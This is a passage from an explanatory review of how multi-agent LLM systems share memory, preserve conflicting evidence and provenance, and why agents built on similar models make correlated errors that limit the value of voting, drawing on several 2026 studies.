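Agents can also share what did not work. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for large web searches that produce tables as answers. A single agent may repeat a fruitless search in slightly different words, and several agents may each try the same one. SearchOS keeps a common record of open tasks, evidence, gaps in the table and failures, and gives each agent only the part relevant to its role.

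The failure record covers unproductive searches, inaccessible websites, abandoned lines of inquiry and rejected claims. Each entry contains the type of failure, a signature that identifies the action within its task, advice on what to do instead, how many times the failure has occurred and when it last occurred. If agent A can't open the site that holds a company's quarterly statements, the entry might advise other agents to look for copies elsewhere. If agent B then fails in the same way, the count rises and the advice against another attempt becomes stronger. Software that monitors the agents' tool calls can add entries automatically, so the record doesn't depend entirely on agents reporting their failures.

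Zhang and colleagues tested SearchOS on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 questions that each require a table of facts. SearchOS filled in 79.7 per cent of the required entries correctly, compared with 74.2 per cent for the best competing system. Of the entries it gave, 83.9 per cent were right, compared with 83.8 per cent for the most precise competitor. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from finding more of the facts. The scores use the best of three runs for each question, so they are higher than a user should expect from one attempt.

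It is unclear how much the failure record contributed to this result. Zhang and colleagues varied the table structure, the scheduling of agents and the library of stored search methods, but they did not compare the system with and without its failure record. Such a record can also do harm if, for example, a website is down for five minutes and the resulting warning keeps every agent away for the rest of the search.

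### Sharing without being told to

Agents may use a shared store even when nobody tells them it is shared. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* describes runs in which four copies of a model each had a short arithmetic task and what looked like its own scratch space. Two of the agents each needed a result from the other. In one run, one had to add up the digits of 659838 and the other the digits of 861298, and the answer to both tasks was the product of the two sums, 39 × 34 = 1326. Neither agent had the other's number, and no instruction mentioned other agents.

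The researchers tested nine models. A colleague then rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without seeing the original code or results. The table shows six of the models, with the original result first and the replication second. The denominators differ because the researchers excluded runs in which an essential agent gave unusable replies.

| Model | An agent with half the answer wrote to the store | An agent read another's entry | Both agents gave the right answer |
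|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 50 of 50; 50 of 50 | 50 of 50; 50 of 50 | 48 of 50; 50 of 50 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 40 of 40; 50 of 50 | 40 of 40; 50 of 50 | 30 of 40; 39 of 50 |
| gpt-5-nano | 49 of 49; 50 of 50 | 45 of 49; 42 of 50 | 15 of 49; 8 of 50 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 34 of 49; 10 of 28 | 26 of 49; 7 of 28 | 12 of 49; 1 of 28 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 9 of 50; 16 of 50 | 2 of 50; 4 of 50 | 0 of 50; 1 of 50 |
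| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 1 of 50; 0 of 50 | 0 of 50; 0 of 50 | 0 of 50; 0 of 50 |

The differences arose mainly because some models did not share their intermediate results. The differences did not follow the models' general ability, since Claude Haiku 4.5 shared results in every valid run while the higher-tier Claude Sonnet 5 hardly ever did. When the researchers put the partner's result into the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 solved the task in 48 of 50 original runs and all 50 replication runs.

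In a follow-up experiment, each agent had a private store and the same instructions. With gpt-6-astra, the number of runs in which both agents were right fell from 49 of 50 to none, and from 47 to none in the replication. The agents wrote to the private store just as often, which suggests they were taking notes for themselves rather than trying to help a partner.

The original prompt's instruction to check the workspace again before submitting an answer also made a great difference. Without it, gpt-6-astra agents read another agent's entry in only one of 50 runs in each version of the experiment. They all checked the store at the start, when it was empty, but almost none found what a partner wrote later. Designers who want agents to benefit from a shared memory therefore need to tell them when to write and when to look again.

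The researchers planted no false values, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would notice one. A chance event in the run with the digit sums suggests that an agent could if it can work out the value itself. The other two agents had unrelated number sequences, and both saved their answers under the same name. One stored 52 and later found that the other had overwritten it with 77. It could still work out its own sequence, so it rejected 77 and submitted 52. The agents with the digit sums could not check each other in this way. If one had stored 38 instead of 39, both would have multiplied it by 34 and agreed on 1292.

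## The case for a shared store that preserves sources and conflicts

In this third arrangement, agents can read one another's evidence without reducing it to a single agreed version. Each agent records its findings and their sources in a shared store. If two entries contradict each other, the store keeps both and marks the conflict. Advocates hope this will keep disagreement visible, which is the main benefit of separate agents, while letting each agent see evidence that contradicts its own.

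### Overwriting, merging and preserving

In the revenue example, A and B would each write 480 million to a shared store, and C would write 420 million. If each write replaces the previous one, the store keeps only the last figure. When the agents finish in random order, that figure is 480 million two times out of three. Either way, an agent that reads the store later can't tell that the agents disagreed.

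A store that merges similar entries combines the reports from A and B. This removes a repetition, but the combined entry will seem to have two independent sources unless it also records that the article copied the filing. C's entry is at greater risk because its sentence, "revenue last year was 420 million dollars", differs from A's by a single digit, so software that compares wording may discard it as another copy.

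A store that preserves conflicts lists the filing and the article as sources for 480 million and the quarterly statements as the source for 420 million. It also flags that the two figures can't both be right. An agent that reads these entries still can't determine the true revenue from them, but it can identify the conflict and the documents to check.

### Conflicts shown when memory is read

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a store of this kind. Agents can add records to it but never edit or delete them. A record is a piece of evidence, a claim, a retraction or a decision. Each claim has a subject, an attribute and a value (for example, the company, last year's revenue and 480 million), along with its evidence, its origin, a confidence level and a time. The system merges copies of the store on different machines by keeping every record that appears in any copy, so the order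 in which records arrive doesn't affect the result.

An agent that discovers the mistyped digit adds a retraction. It can retract one entry by its identifier, or it can retract the claim by its meaning, "last year's revenue was 480 million". Retracting by meaning deactivates A's and B's entries together, as well as any copy that arrives later, and the agent doesn't need to know their identifiers. The retracted entries remain in the history. However, the published design has no operation for reversing a mistaken retraction, so if an agent later found good evidence for 480 million, its new claim would be inactive from the start.

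The system checks for conflicts when an agent reads the store. It sets aside retracted claims, groups the rest by subject and attribute, and compares their values. Designers specify in advance which attributes can have only one value and which values count as equal. For example, a company has one revenue figure for a year, so claims of 480 million and 420 million conflict. Claims that name different subsidiaries don't, because a company can have several. A component called a resolver then picks a value or declines to choose. Its choice applies only to the current task and can't change the stored claims, so another agent can reopen the question.

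Volkov and colleagues compared StateFuse with simpler stores that received the same information and used the same rules for choosing an answer. One of these rules, the cautious rule, declines to answer when the competing values are closely matched. In the first test, the memory contained conflicting facts for each of 282 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark.

| Store | Rule | Right | Wrong | Conflicts shown |
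|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFuse | Always answer | 97.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Plain list of current values | Always answer | 97.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Raw log of all entries | Always answer | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Latest value only | Always answer | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| StateFuse | Cautious | 64.9% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Plain list of current values | Cautious | 64.9% | 2.1% | 100% |

Keeping only the latest value did not reduce accuracy, because the latest fact was usually the right answer. Overwriting is reasonable when a fact, such as a customer's address, has changed. But the revenue figures describe the same year, so the order in which agents wrote them doesn't show which is right.

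The cautious rule prevented too few errors on these questions to justify withholding so many answers. It withheld 93 and reduced the number of wrong answers from seven to six (counts calculated from the percentages).

It did much better in a second test, in which agents acted on what they remembered in 50 artificial tasks. Every store had the same budget for verifying facts beforehand. When the store kept only the latest value, agents succeeded in 60 per cent of tasks and acted confidently on a wrong value in the rest. Keeping the competing values raised success to 80 per cent, and adding the cautious rule, which let agents hold back, raised it to 100 per cent.

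StateFuse did no better than a plain list in either test. Volkov and colleagues argue that it makes contradictions visible and corrections traceable, but don't claim that it is generally more accurate. Its distinctive advantage was retraction by meaning, which succeeded in all 13 correction tasks, while retraction by identifier succeeded in 10. The researchers caution that most of their tests are synthetic and that the main outside evidence comes from one part of one benchmark.

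### Withdrawn sources

A correction also has to reach the conclusions agents have drawn from a faulty entry. Suppose a fourth agent, D, reads A's figure and writes that the company has overtaken its main rival. If the company then withdraws its filing, D's conclusion loses its support, but D's sentence doesn't mention the filing.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with derivation links, which record the sources and earlier entries that each new entry came from. D's entry links to A's, and A's links to the filing. After someone withdraws the filing, the system can follow these links and mark both entries as affected. It multiplies each affected entry's trust score by 0.15 but keeps the entry so that people can later reconstruct what happened. Before an agent acts, the system checks the supporting entries again and may block the action or request new verification.

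The researchers tested this on 2,700 artificial tasks, including 450 in which somebody withdrew permission to use a source. MAP-Graph blocked the action in all 450. A comparison system that stored similar details about each entry but didn't follow the links allowed 39 per cent, about as many as agents with no shared memory. MAP-Graph still approved 90 per cent of the harmless tasks.

When Wang and colleagues kept the links but removed the check before each action, the system allowed 35 per cent of the actions that relied on withdrawn sources. All these figures come from single runs with a small model, and the benchmark specified for the system which sources had lost their permission. MAP-Graph doesn't check for contradictions, so in the revenue example it would keep treating the filing as valid until somebody withdrew it.

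Its links can also be too broad. An entry that an agent writes from a discussion links to everything the agent had retrieved or could see, even if the agent didn't rely on it. If C had read A's figure before adding up the quarterly statements, C's correct total would link to the filing, and withdrawing the filing would cast doubt on that total. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of such records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influenced it. They found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain of provenance.

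### Checking for duplicates before contradictions

A store with a reliable way to detect contradictions can still miss them if another process removes the evidence first. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found this problem in MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. MemClaw rejects a new entry if its text is too similar to an existing one. It checks for contradictions only after accepting an entry, so it can reject a contradictory entry without detecting the conflict.

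The researchers sent MemClaw 200 pairs of contradictory statements. It stored both statements in 90 of the pairs and detected the contradiction every time. Overall, it detected only 98 of the 200 contradictions, because it had rejected 206 of the 400 statements as near-duplicates. Contradictory statements are especially likely to trigger such a filter, since "the service runs in region X" and "the service runs in region Y" are almost the same sentence. If A writes its revenue figure first, the filter could reject C's as a copy, and the evidence of the mistake would never enter the store.

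The test shows that this can happen but not how often it would in practice. Many of the rejected statements were exact duplicates, partly because the test program produced repetitive text, and Margalit and colleagues could not fully separate the two causes. They propose checking for contradictions first when an entry has a structured value, or relaxing the similarity filter for such entries.

An earlier version of their experiment found no contradictions, partly because they looked for the result before the check had run. They also used an attribute, "deployment region", that MemClaw did not treat as having only one value, so the service skipped the check. A store that relies on definitions of which attributes can have only one value will miss contradictions wherever those definitions are incomplete.

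MemClaw also resolves the conflicts it finds by marking the older entry as outdated and linking the newer one to it. Unlike overwriting, this keeps the history, but a reader who searches only for current entries still gets whichever figure arrived last.

The service preserved provenance well. The researchers stored 50 chains of four entries (an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a verification, in that order) and could trace every chain back with the right author at each step. But the test program supplied the links, so the result doesn't show whether agents would record them correctly.

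### Combining separate memories

The same choice arises when agents keep their own stores and exchange claims later. Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, give each store a procedure for dealing with an incoming claim:

1. Reject the claim if it is out of date or no longer active.
2. Insert it as new if the store holds nothing related.
3. If it contradicts the closest related claim, keep both and link them as a conflict.
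4. If it states the same fact in the same context, merge the two.
5. Otherwise, keep both and link them as related.

The contradiction check comes before merging, which avoids MemClaw's problem. In the paper's example, a store holds the rule "customer data must be retained for seven years". A paraphrase from the same jurisdiction merges with it, while a rule that the data must be deleted after two years counts as a conflict. An identically worded retention rule from another jurisdiction stays separate because it is a different law. The merged paraphrase remains in the store but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

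Lovén and colleagues tested the procedure on 104 constructed pairs of claims, 78 of which should have stayed separate. It wrongly merged seven of the 78 when it used similarity of wording without a contradiction check, and one when the check was added. The check found only 23 per cent of contradictions when it was limited to near-identical sentences, but 96 per cent when it examined every pair that was at least loosely related.

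The wider check raises more false alarms. In a test on 48 pairs from a public question-answering dataset, the language model that detects contradictions found all eight that the researchers had created by swapping values. It also flagged about 13 pairs that didn't conflict, a figure calculated from the reported precision. Eight contradictions are too few to establish how often it would miss one.

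MELD compares an incoming claim with its closest match, and occasionally with a second candidate, so it can miss a conflict with some other entry. It also can't detect a conflict that appears only when three or more entries are considered together, such as the one between the annual figure and four separate quarterly figures.

### One record for several witnesses

*Agentsensus* (Pan, 2026) takes the opposite approach and merges equivalent memories wherever possible. The system simulates story worlds in which each character is an agent. If ten officers attend a war council, the usual design stores ten nearly identical memories, which may come to differ as the characters retell them. Agentsensus stores one memory and lists all ten officers as its owners. To find duplicates, it searches the store for up to five similar entries, and a language model decides whether one of them describes the same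 event. If so, the system combines the lists of owners and keeps the shorter text.

Pan ran simulations based on *Hamlet*, two classical Chinese novels and a timeline of the war between Russia and Ukraine. In them, Agentsensus wrote 22 to 44 per cent fewer entries than whichever of three other designs wrote the fewest. Language models rated its results about as good as those of the other designs. Agentsensus had the best score in four of 16 comparisons, and in the other 12 it trailed by no more than scores varied when the same text was scored repeatedly.

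This is good evidence that a story can continue well with merged memories, but it provides little evidence about catching factual errors. The judges considered whether events fitted the original work, whether characters developed as they did in the held-back part of it, the quality of the narrative, and whether characters pursued their goals. Nobody planted a false memory to see whether an agent would notice. Stories also depend on mistakes that go uncorrected. Hamlet stabs Polonius because he takes him for the king, and a memory system that warned him would prevent a death the plot depends on.

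The merged records also lost information that matters for tracing errors. In 44 of the 147 merges Pan could check (30 per cent), the surviving text dropped a named character. For example, "Emperor Xian ordered Xiahou Yuan to ride out" became "Xiahou Yuan rode out". Keeping the shorter text would likewise remove the source from "revenue was 480 million, according to the annual filing" when it merged with "revenue was 480 million". Pan notes that keeping the longer text would be a small change. Five of the 147 merges joined different events, and Agentsensus has no way to undo a wrong merge.

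### The costs of keeping everything

Merging can save a lot of storage. When Pan switched it off in one simulated world, the store held 20,669 entries instead of 6,590. But Pan acknowledges that the largest Agentsensus store, with about 7,000 entries, was too small to strain retrieval. At that size, saving storage is a weak reason on its own to discard a source.

Duplicates do more harm when they compete for space in an agent's context. Lovén and colleagues divided the material for 200 questions among three memories, with some facts repeated in different words, and then combined the memories. When the system retrieved five entries per question, a store that kept every copy visible supplied 59.5 per cent of the facts needed. MELD supplied 63.0 per cent, with about 11 per cent fewer visible entries, and a single central store supplied 61.9 per cent. MELD's advantage over the store with every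 copy disappeared when the system retrieved 20 entries, but this made the context longer. Because MELD hides merged paraphrases instead of deleting them, a store can avoid most of the harm from duplicates without losing the record of who reported what.

A small store doesn't guarantee short contexts either. Agentsensus also returned entries linked to each search result, so its agents typically received 32 entries per search, compared with five in the other designs. The extra entries may have helped its quality scores.

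Unresolved conflicts are the most serious drawback. Margalit and colleagues count lasting contradictions as a failure of shared memory, because an agent that reads two incompatible entries has no principled way to choose between them. Preserving both entries is useful only if somebody has the time and means to investigate. In the 200-question test, MELD flagged 117 possible conflicts, and nobody checked how many were real.

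A fixed rule could settle conflicts without an investigation. Lovén and colleagues suggest preferring the more authoritative source, then the more recent one, then the one with more evidence, but they leave open whether this order is right and don't apply it automatically. In the revenue example, the rule would probably select the annual filing's figure of 480 million over C's sum of the quarterly statements.

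## Whether several agents amount to several independent checks

The jury theorem and the odds calculations behind the case for separation assume that agents err independently. An aggregator that counts votes relies on the same assumption, and so does a store that lists how many agents support an entry. The value of each additional agent therefore depends on how often the agents fail together.

### Errors with a common cause

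The three agents in the earlier example are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, such as a table layout that their common model always misreads, that cause makes all three wrong in 5 per cent of cases. In the other 95 per cent, each agent errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time, which brings its total error rate to 10 per cent.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Half of each agent's errors from a common cause |
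|---|---|---|
| All right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| One wrong, two right | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| Two wrong, one right | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| All wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |

All three agents are now wrong in about 5 per cent of cases instead of 0.1 per cent. The majority is wrong in 5.8 per cent of cases, which is still better than a single agent's 10 per cent, but in most of these cases all three agents agree, so the aggregator gets no warning. The odds that a unanimous answer is right also fall from 729 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

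Adding agents can't solve this problem. Even a hundred agents would all be wrong whenever the common cause is present, so their majority vote would be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time.

### The effective number

Statisticians summarize such overlap with an effective number, the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the correlated ones. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *r* be the average correlation between two agents' scores over many questions. It is 0 if the agents err independently and 1 if they are always wrong together. The effective number of *n* agents is then

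*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. If each score has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*. If each pair of scores has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is how many independent scores would give an average with that same variance.

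Eight votes with a correlation *r* of 0.3 are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent votes. As the number of agents grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation it cannot exceed about 3.3.

| Correlation | 3 agents | 8 agents | 32 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
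| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In the common-cause example, the correlation is about 0.47, so the three agents are equivalent to about one and a half independent agents. The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to the reliability of a vote, which also depends on how accurate the agents are and whether they give the same wrong answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, attribute the correlation between copies of one model to differences in how difficult the questions are for that model. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of error on every question, its copies err independently and a vote will help. Another model might always be right on nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. It has the same error rate, but its copies always fail together, so the correlation is 1. Fortuna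 and Bertalanič measured correlations between 0.64 and 0.93 for 13 openly available models. At those values, 30 copies of a model are worth between 1.1 and 1.5 independent agents.

### A precedent in software engineering

Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, a method proposed in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voting component accepts the majority's output. The method relies on the assumption that programs written independently will also fail independently.

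Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions, and each version went through a million automated tests. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the individual versions as extremely reliable. But more than one version failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level.

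Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that the experiment examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The result shows that programmers who don't see each other's code can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. It doesn't show that several versions are no better than one.

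Cost was the other obstacle, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with the idea again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The lower cost doesn't make the versions' failures any more independent.

### Many reports from one document

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Marc Bara uses a simple model to separate errors in a document from errors agents make when reading it. Suppose a document gives a company's revenue with an error of variance σ². Each agent that reads it adds a reading error of variance ν², and we assume for now that these reading errors are independent.

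If *m* agents read the same document and an aggregator averages their reports, the reading errors partly cancel out, but the document's own error remains. The variance of the average is

σ² + ν²/*m*.

Precision is 1 divided by the variance. As more agents read the same document, precision rises towards 1/σ², the precision of the document itself. If each agent instead reads a different document with its own unrelated error, the documents' errors average out along with the agents' reading errors. The variance is then (σ² + ν²)/*m*, so precision grows in proportion to the number of documents, *m*.

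The effective-number formula is exact in this model, with *r* equal to σ²/(σ² + ν²), the document's share of the total variance. Several reports from one document can therefore be worth more than one report, because a second reader may get right what the first misread. They are worth only one if no reader ever misreads the document.

Agents that run on the same model may misread a document in the same way. If their reading errors have a correlation of γ, the precision of their combined estimate can't exceed 1/(σ² + γν²), however many agents read the document. Adding readers therefore can't recover all the information it contains.

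Bara tested these predictions with memos about invented companies, whose quarterly revenue averaged about 500. Each memo gave the revenue of one division, a second division's revenue as a percentage of the first, and a third division's growth since the previous quarter. The agents, all copies of one small model, had to work out the total. The total from each memo's figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 50. Because the companies were invented, the model could not know the answers from its training.

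An aggregator combined the reports into an estimate with a 95 per cent interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95 times out of 100. One version treated every report as independent. Its intervals contained the true revenue in 94.0 per cent of 300 cases when it had one report per company, but in only 26.3 per cent when it had 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports made the estimates only slightly more accurate, but the aggregator narrowed its intervals as if the 32 reports came from separate memos.

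Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the intervals contained the true revenue in 40.0 per cent of cases. When each report had its own memo, they did so in 92.7 per cent, the same rate as for an aggregator that accounted for shared memos. The fault therefore lay in treating repeated readings of one memo as separate evidence.

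Accounting for shared memos did not fully correct the aggregator's intervals. With one memo, they contained the true revenue in 85 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the number of reports, because the aggregator still treated reading errors as independent. Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.719, using 100 other companies. With an aggregator that used this figure, the intervals contained the true revenue in 94.0 to 95.3 per cent of cases. Bara calls this part of the study exploratory because he decided to test correlated reading errors only after the simpler assumption had failed.

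With the variances from the same 100 companies, the model predicts the following standard deviations for the error of an average report.

| Source of the reports | 1 report | 32 reports | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memo, independent reading errors | 87 | 52 | 50 |
| One memo, reading errors correlated at 0.719 | 87 | 79 | 79 |
| A separate memo for each report | 87 | 15 | 0 |

In the middle row, 32 agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The actual averages roughly matched this, as the standard deviation fell from 96 for one report to 87 for the average of 32.

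The size of these effects may not carry over to other systems. Bara used one small model, which was unreliable at arithmetic, and artificial memos of a single type. A more capable model might make fewer reading errors, in which case additional readers of a document would add even less. The corrected aggregators also needed information on which reports came from the same memo, which generally can't be determined from the reports alone.

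### Panels of different models

Designers often try to avoid shared errors by using models from several developers. Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people for each pair.

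The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The effective-number formula gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent voters for the nine models, and at most about 2.6 for a panel of any size with this correlation. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time.

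All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 0.02 per cent that Kohli calculated for independent voters.

Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning of error. The majority was wrong on about 37 per cent of the pairs where the models disagreed, and Kohli's figures imply that these pairs accounted for about nine tenths of its errors. But the models disagreed on 68 per cent of all pairs, so an aggregator that investigated every disagreement would have had to recheck most of them.

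Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer. Kohli found similar values on other sets of questions, including one where the panel was right 93 per cent of the time.

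In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, each with four options. The models had no access to documents or the internet. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

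Some of the hardest questions show how different models can make errors for the same reason. Two required a specific resolution that nobody had given the models, and another concerned a court ruling from after their training. The models also tended to miss answers such as "none of the above" because another option looked plausible. More models of the same kind would have had the same difficulties.

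Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is true only in comparison with the best model. The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent accuracy, and the vote beat that average by almost 10 percentage points. In Kohli's main test, the panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points. A vote is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, though someone who does know may get better answers from that model alone.

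Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions.

The errors of better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, examined more than 350 language models. According to the summary in *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on the risks of using similar AI systems together, when two models both made a mistake on the same benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

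### The limit on large committees

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied how committees perform when their members vote to approve or reject an item. They asked 28 models to check factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, producing 174,384 votes.

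Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which is common to all the models. The "latent correlation" is the share of the score's variance that comes from this common part. It is usually higher than the correlation between errors, so it is the wrong value to use in the effective-number formula. For repeated votes by one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote. For openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.6.

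With a positive latent correlation ρ, errors don't disappear however large the committee becomes. If each member is right with probability *p*, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For members who are right 80 per cent of the time and have a latent correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14 per cent. An infinitely large committee would remove less than a third of a single member's errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same limit for an aggregator that knows exactly how the members' errors depend on one another. A cleverer way of counting votes therefore can't remove it.

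The aggregator can still decide how many approvals to require, and a simple majority is often a poor choice. If approving a faulty program does more harm than rejecting a sound one, the committee should require more approvals. Li and Hai chose thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half. Weighting the two kinds of error by their harm reduced the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with a simple majority, and accounting for correlations between members reduced the remaining loss by about 3 per cent. Unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than approval by most of the committee, if members fail together on bad items more often than they agree on good ones.

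### When wrong answers scatter

Defenders of voting reply that wrong answers often differ, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. If each agent gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10 per cent, the right answer will almost certainly receive the most votes in a large group. With the same accuracy on a yes-or-no question, a large group would almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

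Voting suits problems whose answers are numbers. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system made eight attempts at each problem with an openly available OpenAI model and chose an answer by weighted vote. Nitarach puts the accuracy of a single attempt at 69 per cent, or 34 to 35 problems. With voting, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

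Nitarach goes further and claims that the correlation between attempts was already zero or negative. The evidence for this is unsound because the calculation takes one problem at a time and uses the same few votes to estimate both the success rate and the correlation. With *N* attempts and a mixture of right and wrong answers, it always produces −1/(*N* − 1), however the votes split. Eight attempts give −0.143 and three give −0.5, the values that Nitarach reports. Testing whether attempts fail together requires comparing problems to see whether failures are concentrated on some of them.

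Scattered errors help a vote only if the right answer is the model's most common one. As a model answers the same question repeatedly, the vote settles on whichever answer it gives most often. Fortuna and Bertalanič used this fact to predict the accuracy of groups of up to 30 copies to within half a percentage point on average. On a set of school mathematics problems, single agents were right 34.3 per cent of the time. At least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4 per cent of the problems, but increasing the group from two agents to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 points. On most of the problems that some agents solved but the vote got wrong, a wrong answer was more common than the right one.

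Most of these models had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first benefited more from voting across the five sets of questions, gaining 7.2 and 2.8 points when the group grew from one agent to 30. The others changed by no more than a point in either direction. Different lines of reasoning can lead a model to different answers, which gives the vote more than one answer to choose from. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič simply made one model choose its words more randomly, its copies' errors became less correlated and the vote became no more accurate, because the added variety was mostly new wrong answers.

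### Different prompts, models and sources

The easiest way to make agents differ is to give them different instructions. Nitarach tried this on some attempts, with instructions to start with small cases, work backwards from the conditions, or classify the problem before solving it.

| Instructions for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All original | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
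| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each kind | 38 |
| All "small cases first" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify, then solve" | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that diverse prompts make the system worse. The results don't quite establish that, because each alternative in the table was run only once and the original system's score varied between 34 and 42. But they show no sign of a useful gain. The alternative instructions tended to lower the accuracy of individual attempts, and any reduction in shared errors was too small to compensate. Replacing the model with a smaller one had a much clearer effect, reducing the score by about eight problems.

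Kohli found the same with the panel of nine judges. Changing the wording, reordering the possible answers and adding randomness all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, so different models may reason their way to the same mistake.

Changing the model achieves more, but the developer is a poor guide to which models will complement one another. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different ones (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Turkmen and colleagues found a larger difference on medical questions, with latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. When they selected five models by how much each would add to those already chosen,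 the group's error rate was 16.3 per cent, compared with 17.0 per cent for groups selected by accuracy alone. A selection method that put too much weight on avoiding similar answers chose weak models and did worse than both.

Mixing models helps more when their answers are numbers that can be averaged. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Copies of one model tended to err in the same direction, so averaging five of them reduced the error by only about 6 per cent. Averaging five different models reduced it by 26 per cent and gave better estimates than the best single model, because one model's overestimate could offset another's underestimate. On questions with a single right answer, the same five models as a group did better than their average member but worse than their best.

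Varying the sources had the largest effect in Bara's experiment, even though every agent used the same model. Sixteen readings of one memo contained little more information than one reading, while readings of 16 different memos behaved almost like independent evidence. The agents' reading errors must therefore have been strongly correlated within each memo but largely unrelated between memos. An error that the model makes in every document, such as mistaking thousands for millions, would not cancel out. Bara also warns that documents with no recorded connection can still share an origin.

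## What changes when agents see each other's answers

Agents that never communicate can still make correlated errors because they share a model or a source. Communication can increase that correlation, by an amount that depends on whether agents pass on their evidence or only their conclusions.

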